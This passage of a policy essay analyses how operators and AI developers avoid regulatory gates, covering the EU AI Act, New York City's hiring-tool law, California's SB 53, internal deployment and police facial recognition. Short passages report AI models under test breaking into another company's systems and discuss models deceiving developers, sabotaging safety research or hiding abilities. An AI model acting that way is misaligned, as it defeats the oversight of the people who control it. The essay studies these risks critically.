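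She finds the four grounds vague and far-reaching, and would have preferred the risk level to follow directly from the intended use. She also objects that providers can start selling as soon as they finish their own assessment, that the public can't read the assessment, and that authorities may lack the time and staff to test its claims. She suggests that lobbying may explain the design, but says this is speculation.

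Wachter's view that the EU rarely does without central approval seems too strong, since makers of most machinery have long declared for themselves that their products meet EU law. But a provider using Article 6(3) declares that the requirements don't apply to it. That deserves more scrutiny than a declaration of compliance because it removes all the later steps at once.

Defenders of self-assessment reply that reviewing every claim would take too many staff. Suppose providers claimed 10,000 exemptions a year and an official needed two days to check each one (invented figures). That would take 20,000 working days, or about 91 inspectors working 220 days a year. Most of them would spend their time confirming that obviously low-risk products, such as translation software, are low-risk, and the sellers would have to wait. Defenders also argue that it would be odd to require outside approval for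 a claim to be low-risk when most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III may check their own products.

This is a good argument against reviewing every claim, but it doesn't justify reviewing almost none. With the same figures, randomly checking 5% of claims would take 1,000 days, the work of fewer than five inspectors. Deciding whether a CV tool ranks people is also much quicker than testing whether it ranks them fairly. Random checks would let authorities estimate how often providers misclassify their systems, though they would miss companies that never registered.

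### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. It forbids an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

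The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so publishing a ratio of 0.75 may lead to a lawsuit. This gives employers a reason besides price to avoid the audit.

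Whether an employer needs the audit depends on the definition of the tool. The law covers software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then narrowed that phrase in its rules. An employer meets it only if it does one of the following:

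- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including a person's judgement

An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and a work sample 20% is outside the second condition, because the score only ties with the interview. If the employer changed the score to 41% and the interview to 39%, it would need an audit. Outsiders can't see these weights, and many recruiters have never put numbers on them. If the software rejects some applicants before anyone interviews them, it appears to meet the first condition for those applicants, whatever weight its score has later.

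For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for public signs that they were following the law. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so each type of document turned up for fewer than 5% of the employers.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have given it too little weight to meet the definition. A few may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. The rest should have published an audit and didn't. Employers don't have to explain why they consider themselves outside the law, so the researchers couldn't tell these groups apart and called the result "null compliance". The study is still strong evidence of a flaw in the law's design, because even a diligent search can't establish whether employers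 comply.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. Between July 2023 and June 2025, the department received only two complaints about hiring tools. When the auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

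The auditors' cases are only "potential" because the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. Still, they found 17 at the same companies where the department found one, which suggests that the department wasn't looking very hard. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers behaved well. Applicants usually learn from the notice that software has scored them, so those who never receive one are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

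### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 lets the largest developers of advanced models write much of the rule and decide when it applies. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before deployment. The statute doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are enough. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

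*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach. It argues that companies have much of the technical expertise, and that legislators who fix detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones. Letting companies design their practices and disclose the evidence behind them gives the government material for better rules later. The approach also relies on public bodies being able to verify what companies claim, and the report accepts that California must still strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

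The main objection is that a company bound by its own promises has a reason to promise less. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the purposes of the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law doesn't enforce. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules, describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. A more charitable explanation is that a company can risk setting ambitious voluntary goals only if missing one doesn't expose it to a fine.

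Companies can also decide that a clear promise doesn't apply to a particular model. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. By Gallagher's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, which could be chance, but is also the kind of score we would expect if companies tuned models to their own limits.

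In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that existing evaluations covered the mode because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had also run further safety evaluations. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the group suspected from the timing that the mode had been running on the new model, but only Google could readily confirm this.

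### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks models by how much harm their capabilities could enable. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

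The Midas Project alleged that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have added them before deployment, which would mean it had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It set out that condition in the new model's safety report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

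Several outside readers disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the AI writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right, because OpenAI instead interpreted its own rule in the report that accompanied the model, when a strict reading would have been most disruptive.

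OpenAI's reading also requires a judgement that the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinion, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's judgement but doesn't refute it, because a model can top benchmarks and still fall short of the level of autonomy the framework refers to.

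OpenAI deserves some credit for rating the model High on incomplete evidence and publishing its reasoning. If a cautious rating brings accusations of law-breaking, the next company may rate its model just below the threshold to avoid them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the policy's earlier, stricter version. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

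The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation appears to have been published since. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't take the question to court itself. Without a decision from the state, OpenAI's interpretation stands in practice, and other developers don't know how freely they can interpret their own frameworks.

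### Reasons, presumptions and rulings

The least burdensome remedy is to make operators publish their reasons for considering themselves outside a rule. The EU could restore the short summary it removed from the database. Providers must already write a full assessment, so a summary would add perhaps an hour of work, plus some legal checking because competitors and claimants would read it. New York City could require any employer that uses software to score candidates to post either an audit or a short statement of why it doesn't need one. Researchers could then tell apart most of the employers that *Null Compliance* had to group together. Some statements would be boilerplate, but an employer that falsely claimed to give the score little weight would have done so in writing.

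Under a presumption of coverage, a system is covered when the facts are unclear. New York could presume that any software that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit unless the employer proves otherwise. Employers would then have to record how they use scores, which is a significant burden for a small shop that hires through a job website. A simple exception for the smallest employers would remove much of that burden. The AI Act already places the burden of proof on the provider in principle, because a system on the Annex III list is high-risk unless the provider can demonstrate one of the four grounds. The presumption will have little effect if authorities rarely ask providers to do so.

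A similar presumption for company frameworks would resolve ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance contracts. OpenAI would then have needed either the safeguards or a clearer framework before it released the model. A milder version would let a company clarify its framework at any time but apply the clarification only to later models. Both versions would encourage careful drafting, but they would also encourage companies to promise less, as Anthropic's separate compliance document suggests. They would therefore work only alongside a legal minimum for a framework's contents.

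An operator in real doubt could instead ask an authority for a binding ruling. Under EU customs law, for example, an importer who is unsure how to classify a product can apply for a decision that binds customs authorities throughout the EU, normally for three years. The seller of the tool that checks nursing licences could do the same, and if the authority published its answer without the trade secrets, other sellers could follow it.

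Rulings help honest operators most, because a company that expects an unwelcome answer won't ask. A ruling would be only as reliable as the facts the company supplied, and should lapse if the product changes. Companies would look for the most lenient of the 27 national authorities, so the EU would need a shared register of applications and a ban on applying twice. In California, a ruling could have settled what "in conjunction with" meant for GPT-5.3-Codex before the release. But the Attorney General's office would have needed staff who understood the tests, and OpenAI would have had to hold the model back until they answered.

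## Internal use, limited previews and third parties

Even a developer that knows a gate covers its model can often use the model before the gate applies. Many AI rules place the gate at "release", "deployment" or "placing on the market". That timing suits toys and medicines, which can hardly hurt the public before they go on sale, but an AI company can use a model internally for months, or offer it to the public as a preview that it doesn't count as a full release. An organisation that is not allowed to run a system can also ask another organisation to run it and pass on the result.

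### Models at work inside the company

Internal deployment, in which a company uses its own model without offering it to customers, often comes well before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. He also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that companies' best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

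Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. Relaxing some safeguards is reasonable when the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, but any harm could still reach people outside the company.

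In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested, some of them unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* lists this among the year's first major incidents. A safety check required only at release could not have protected Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during testing.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

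Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps in how they treat internal deployment:

- Scope: the rules often leave it unclear whether internal use triggers any duties, or where exempt research ends and ordinary use begins.
- Timing: the rules assume a product that stays much the same between assessments, but a company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools every day.
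- Information: regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for.

| Rule | Does internal use trigger duties? | When must the developer reassess? | What do regulators receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once the company puts a system into service for its own use | When capabilities change materially, in the provider's judgement | A high-level safety framework and serious-incident reports; detailed model reports on market placement |
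| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers, but "extensively" has no definition | At a yearly review of the framework, and on model changes that meet the company's own criteria | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a register of large developers |
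| S.2938 (Senate bill) | Developers must join the testing programme, but the ban on deploying without complying covers only release outside the company | No set point for internal models; the programme's plan gets yearly updates | Code, training data and model weights, on request |

The timing gap can open even if no one decides to avoid a rule. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and adds tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company may have judged each change too small to report.

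The information gap is the hardest to close because a regulator can demand a developer's training compute and capabilities only if the law covers that developer, and it needs those same facts to establish that the law does. Under S.2938, the Department of Energy could ask for a model's weights only if it knew the model existed. A company that didn't release its model could ignore the testing programme undetected for years unless an employee reported it. New York can learn from its register which large developers to ask, but not which systems they run internally.

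All this comes from reading legal texts. Kwon and Casper don't count how many companies have used the gaps, and internal systems that leave no signs visible from outside would be hard to count.

### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

The AI Act does not state explicitly whether it covers internal deployment, and Pistillo calls the question open. He argues that it does, starting from Article 2, which applies the Act to providers that put AI systems "into service". The Act defines that phrase to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its engineers in Paris an unreleased coding assistant has arguably put it into service.

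Being within the Act's scope may have little effect on that assistant, because writing software isn't a high-risk use listed in Annex III. The duties for models with systemic risk matter more, but Article 2 applies the Act to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own AI system and put that system into service. An internal model usually needs connections to tools and data before it can do much work, so most internal models at leading companies would be covered.

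The best argument against him is in the same recital, which releases a provider from the model duties if it uses its own model only in-house, its products and services for customers don't depend on that work, and nobody's rights are affected. This would cover a model that tidies up the minutes of staff meetings, but probably not one that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial model, since the company is using it to make a product. The Act's exclusion for scientific research is unlikely to help the company either, because Kwon and Casper don't read it as covering the development of commercial models.

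Much of the information gap in Europe depends on whether Pistillo is right about Recital 97. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the model rules, requires a detailed report before a model goes on the market. If he is right, that report should also be due before many internal uses. Otherwise, the European Commission will mostly see a general description of the company's procedures. The Commission can test this reading because its powers to request information and access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

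### California's reports on internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report. But according to the text reproduced by AGORA, large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also explain how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".

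Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can instead choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the legislature made the summaries confidential and exempted them from the state's public-records law.

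This is a reporting duty rather than a gate, because the company can keep using the model in the meantime. The office also receives only summaries, not the underlying test data. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Kwon and Casper also found no independent check on the summaries.

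A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not even count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report separately. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. The rest covers models that deceive their own developer to undermine its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A company that lost control of a model during a test, with no injuries and modest damage, could argue that it had no such incident to report.

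The public will learn little from either kind of report. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly report on safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. The yearly report will contain anonymised totals, and the law doesn't require it to cover the summaries on internal use.

Employees are therefore the most likely source of an early warning. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for concerns and to send monthly updates on any investigation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that employees can also sue over retaliation. But the protection mainly covers people whose job is to manage safety risks, so an engineer on another team who sees the model misbehave may not be protected.

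### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". Within a week it was offering the model free to all users of its Gemini app. It didn't publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April, 22 days after the release.

In July 2023, Google and other AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to publish reports on all significant new public releases. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also signed commitments that called for openness about how companies assess risks. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited way to gather feedback. She said Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. In August 2025,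 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was honouring them.

Google kept to its own timetable, since general availability came only in June. But a release hardly seems limited when anyone with a Google account can use the model for free. Labeling the model "experimental" would not have protected anyone if it had been dangerous. The commitments were voluntary, so Google didn't bypass a legal gate, but a company could try the same approach under a law that uses a vague word such as "release".

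Anthropic also used the word "preview" in April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave access only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic published a long safety report when it announced the model.

Anthropic's limits on its preview reduced the number of people who could misuse the model, and outsiders could read about its risks from the start. Google's preview label did not restrict who could use the model, and the safety information appeared later. However, restricted access makes it harder for independent researchers to check the company's claims, and it gives the chosen partners a head start over competitors that may need the same protection. It can also serve as good advertising by suggesting that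 the model is too powerful to sell.

A developer might try to use an exception in SB 53 for a public preview. The statute's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This lets outside testers examine a model before the developer publishes its report. But Google described its experimental release as a way to get feedback, and the statute doesn't specify whether the developer's purpose or the user's counts. A court would probably not accept that millions of people asking for recipes and homework help were evaluators, but it would find the question harder if the users were 500 paying companies that had all agreed to fill in a monthly questionnaire.

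Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to protect their own software, which looks like deployment under SB 53. That would have required a transparency report if the model was above the compute threshold, but a safety report of the kind Anthropic published would meet that requirement. The EU rule is clearer. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and the definition makes no exception for experimental versions.

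### Facial recognition by request

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin restricted it in 2020. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in both cities had since turned to neighbouring forces for facial recognition searches. San Francisco's police had asked other agencies for at least five, none of which produced a match, according to the department. Austin's officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in nearby Leander.

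In New Orleans the outside party was a private nonprofit, Project NOLA. A 2022 ordinance let the police use facial recognition to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police had to send images to a state centre, where trained examiners did the search, and report their searches to the city council. In May 2025 the Post found that Project NOLA had also been sending automatic alerts to officers' phones. Its more than 200 cameras searched passing faces for people on a watch list. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The police superintendent had paused them in April 2025 while the department checked whether the arrangement was lawful.

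These figures are minimums, and they don't show how common the practice is. Reporters could count only what they found in records or public statements, and an officer's phone call to a friend in another force may appear in neither. But the cases do show that this kind of bypass takes little effort, since R in the earlier inequality is the time it takes to write an email. The person arrested faces the same risk of a false match as if the city's own officers had run the software, and in New Orleans the trained examiners were missing too.

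San Francisco had foreseen the problem, so its ordinance bars departments from using information obtained from facial recognition as well as the technology itself. It makes an exception for information they receive without asking. The five requests therefore look like plain non-compliance, even though another agency ran the searches. The ordinance's wording didn't prevent the requests, but it makes them easier to punish once somebody finds them.

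### Output used in the European Union

The AI Act treats systems in other countries similarly. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and deployers if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a bank in Dublin sends loan applications to a company in Singapore, which scores them with its own software and returns the scores. The Act covers the Singapore company because the scores are used in the EU, even though the software never enters it. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the company will have high-risk duties from December 2027.

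Pistillo applies the rule to internal deployment. In his example, a foreign developer runs an unreleased system abroad to speed up its AI research, then shares the results with its staff in Europe, who use them in their work. The rule would cover the developer even though neither the model nor any customer was in the EU.

The rule refers to AI systems, so it doesn't directly settle the duties for general-purpose models. Recital 22 describes output "intended" for use in the Union, which could protect a foreign company whose customer forwards a result to Europe without telling the company. A firm could also keep the output abroad and send only a human decision to Europe, as in Yew and colleagues' hypothetical case. A European authority could reasonably treat a refusal letter as the system's output if a clerk in Singapore merely copied the score into it, but the firm would have a better case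 if the clerk had considered the whole application. Either way, the authority would need evidence from a company it can't easily inspect.

### A gate at the first consequential use

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. A gate could apply once the company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Suppose a developer tests a model in February, lets it change live code in March and releases it in July. A gate at first consequential use would apply in March, four months before a gate at release.

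The developer would still decide when the work had become important, and outsiders would not see when that happened. Kwon and Casper's alternative is a numerical limit on how much computation a company may use to run a model before completing an assessment. This limit is easier to verify, but it tracks the risk less closely.

A limit of 10^22 operations (an invented figure) would let a company do a lot of work with an unassessed model before the gate applied. Running a language model takes about two operations per active parameter for each word fragment, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per fragment and could process about 50 billion fragments within the limit. If an AI agent uses 10 million fragments in a day of programming, the company could run 100 agents for 50 days. Lowering the limit would create another problem, because safety tests also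 use computation and a company that tested thoroughly would reach the limit sooner. The rule could exclude computation logged as testing, but it would then have to stop companies from logging ordinary work as tests.

Even a gate in March would not have prevented an accident during testing in February. For models with dangerous capabilities, the testing itself needs a safety condition, such as an outside check of the test environment before the first run.

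### Several smaller gates

Regulators could instead spread the checks over the model's life. The EU code of practice does this in part. Companies that sign it run lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, which can depend on time, training compute, who has access or what tools the model can use. They complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and may continue development only while they judge the risks acceptable. Possible safeguards include phased access for users. However, the companies define acceptable risk themselves and could treat internal use as low-risk.

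Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview describes a small gate of this kind, a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour that the company held before it allowed wide internal use of an early version. The delay is a minor burden, but one day is too short to find problems that appear only after weeks of use. Anthropic designed and ran the review itself, so nobody outside the company could have stopped the model from going into use.

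California may go further. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November. Under these proposals, which are not law, companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models. Developers would need such assessors in place before they could comply with the proposed testing requirement.

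Federal proposals differ on who could intervene. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. This power would work only if somebody outside the company learned of the danger in time.

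### Responsibility for results obtained through others

The most direct remedy for borrowed searches is to hold an organisation responsible for any result it requests, whoever runs the system. San Francisco's exception for unsolicited information keeps such a rule workable. If a shopkeeper uses a consumer app to identify a robber and tells the police, the police shouldn't have to ignore the name. Standing arrangements need a clearer rule. An officer who has installed an alert app doesn't request each alert but has asked for all of them in advance, and a law could count installing the app as a request.

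The rule would be easier to enforce if police had to record the source of every identification and tell the defence whenever it came from facial recognition. An officer could still leave the software out of the report, but would risk losing the case if someone discovered the omission. The requirement would probably cause some prosecutions to fail, including some against guilty people. A city could make such failures less common by letting its police use outside searches that met the same conditions as its own searches.

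A company that buys results from an AI supplier could have a similar duty to check that the supplier has passed the relevant gate. Large companies can write this check into their contracts. A small firm may be unable to verify the supplier's claim, so a reasonable rule would protect a buyer that asked for proof and received a plausible document.

### Research freedom and secrecy

Researchers have a good reason to resist gates on internal use, since they often can't tell whether a model is dangerous until they run it. Safety researchers also need models without the usual safeguards, for example to measure what a model could do for an attacker. If every new version needed approval, researchers would run fewer experiments, or run them on older models and learn less.

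A law could exempt testing and cover only work that the company relies on. That would protect most experiments, but Kwon and Casper point out that the same activity can be both. A model that helps write its successor is doing the company's daily work, and the company also learns from watching it. A time limit might help in these cases. The developer could treat a new model as experimental for, say, 30 days, with restricted permissions, and would then have to assess it or stop using it. Companies would sometimes rename a model to restart the period, so the rule would have to treat closely related versions as one model.

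Secrecy is a harder objection. An unreleased model may be a company's most valuable asset, and a government file on its abilities and location would interest competitors and foreign spies. Regulators in other fields manage this risk. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial plans to the FDA before they test a product on people. But AI regulators would need secure facilities and staff who could understand the material, and the companies they regulate pay such people very well.

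Developers might also have to disclose much less secret information than the objection suggests. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation for developers to tell the federal government how they use AI to build new models. A basic notice could give a model's name, main internal uses and permissions, without code or weights. Regulators would then know which systems to ask about, and could limit more intrusive inspections to the few that seemed dangerous.

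## Waiting periods and what happens when they run out

American proposals for government review of AI models give the regulator between three weeks and two months, partly so that a slow agency can't delay a product indefinitely. The proposals differ in what the developer may do when that time runs out.

### Waits, review clocks and access windows

A minimum wait stops an operator from acting for a set number of days, even if nobody uses those days to check anything. New York City, for example, requires employers to tell candidates about a hiring tool ten business days before using it. A review clock limits how long a reviewer may take to decide. An access window lets the government examine a model for a set period, but the government doesn't have to decide anything at the end, and the developer doesn't need its consent.

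A waiting period can also be the deadline for a review. American law normally makes companies wait 30 days before completing a large merger, and the competition authorities have the same 30 days to review the deal. If the authorities do nothing, the companies may go ahead. The authorities can extend the wait by demanding more information, usually until 30 days after the companies supply it. Companies sometimes withdraw a notification and file it again to give the authorities another 30 days, hoping to avoid the longer inquiry.

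When a waiting period runs out, the default can be to permit deployment, forbid it or permit part of it. The FDA uses opposite defaults for testing and selling a drug. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may generally start 30 days after submitting its plans, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. To sell the drug, it needs the FDA's approval, however long that takes. The difference makes sense because a trial involves a limited number of volunteers monitored by doctors, whereas anyone with a prescription may take a drug that is on sale. A partial default for AI could let a developer supply a few hundred customers while the review continues.

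### The proposals compared

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Period | What the reviewer can do | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Examine the model; no veto | Developer may release |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S.5061) | Senate bill | Access at least 21 days before the model goes on the market | Offer guidance that developers may ignore | Developer may release |
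| AI Safety Board bill | Senate bill; an objection blocked quick passage on 29 September | Access at least 45 days before release | Set enforceable standards for developers | No rule reported |
| American AI Security Act | House bill | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension | Make recommendations that developers must generally carry out | Developer may deploy |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Law | 30 days to answer a request for a real-world test | Approve or refuse the test | Test may start, unless national law requires an express answer |

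The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) creates an access window. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber skills. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive the model early. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August as the deadline for agencies to design the scheme. Drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days of access, and Pillsbury notes that the final order's shorter period attracted attention.

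The words "up to" make the 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offers three days of access still takes part. The window also ends when the model goes to trusted partners, and the order requires no further wait before public release, so a developer could supply its partners on a Monday and everyone else on the Tuesday. The scheme may still affect launch dates, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

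Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, objected to the order the day it appeared because it relied on goodwill. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic had worked with the government over its Mythos model, but argued that the country couldn't count on every developer to do the same.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make access compulsory for any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or "could be modified" to do so (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Developers would have to give the NSA the model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine for noncompliance at at least $100,000 for each day the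 model remains available.

The NSA could not stop the release, however. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the bill as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing system, because the agency would only share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". If the agency found on day 20 that a model could break into the control systems of power stations, the developer could still put it on sale two days later. The power stations could use the warning to start repairing their software, but three weeks is a short time to repair equipment that engineers can't switch off.

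Warner's newer bill has a longer period. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a plan for an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would get access to new models at least 45 days before release and set enforceable standards. Developers would also report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call mentions no power to refuse a particular release and no rule for a review still unfinished on day 45. The board might still be able to act against a developer that broke its standards.

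On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His objection blocked the request, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

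Of the four American designs, only Gottheimer's combines a review deadline with recommendations that developers would generally have to follow. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have full access to the model and could extend the 30-day review once. The recommendations would therefore generally bind a developer only if the NSA finished its review within 60 days.

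A developer that expected unwelcome recommendations would therefore have a reason to delay the review past its deadline. It could answer questions slowly or file when it knew its rivals were filing too. The NSA could protect itself by issuing a hasty recommendation just before the deadline, such as a request for more tests, so that the review would be complete on paper. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations, so the department might be able to define a complete file and a completed review.

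### Silence as approval in Article 60

Article 60 of the AI Act covers whether a provider may test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it. The provider sends a test plan to the authority in the country where the test will take place. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the law treats the plan and the test as approved. In countries whose national law does not recognise approval by silence, the provider must wait for explicit authorisation.

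For the company with the exam grader, the result may depend on which country the school is in. The company could send identical plans to two countries, hear nothing from either, and lawfully start testing in one on day 31 while still waiting in the other. A company that cares more about speed than about a particular school would choose the country that lets it start sooner. Authorities there would receive more plans and have less time for each, so more tests would begin without anyone having read the plan.

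The other conditions in Article 60 limit the damage. A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, and can be extended once by six more. People must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, with an exception for some law-enforcement tests. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output, so a pupil the grader wrongly failed could get a proper mark. The authority can inspect the test without notice and can stop it. These conditions resemble those of a drug trial, which makes approval by silence easier to defend.

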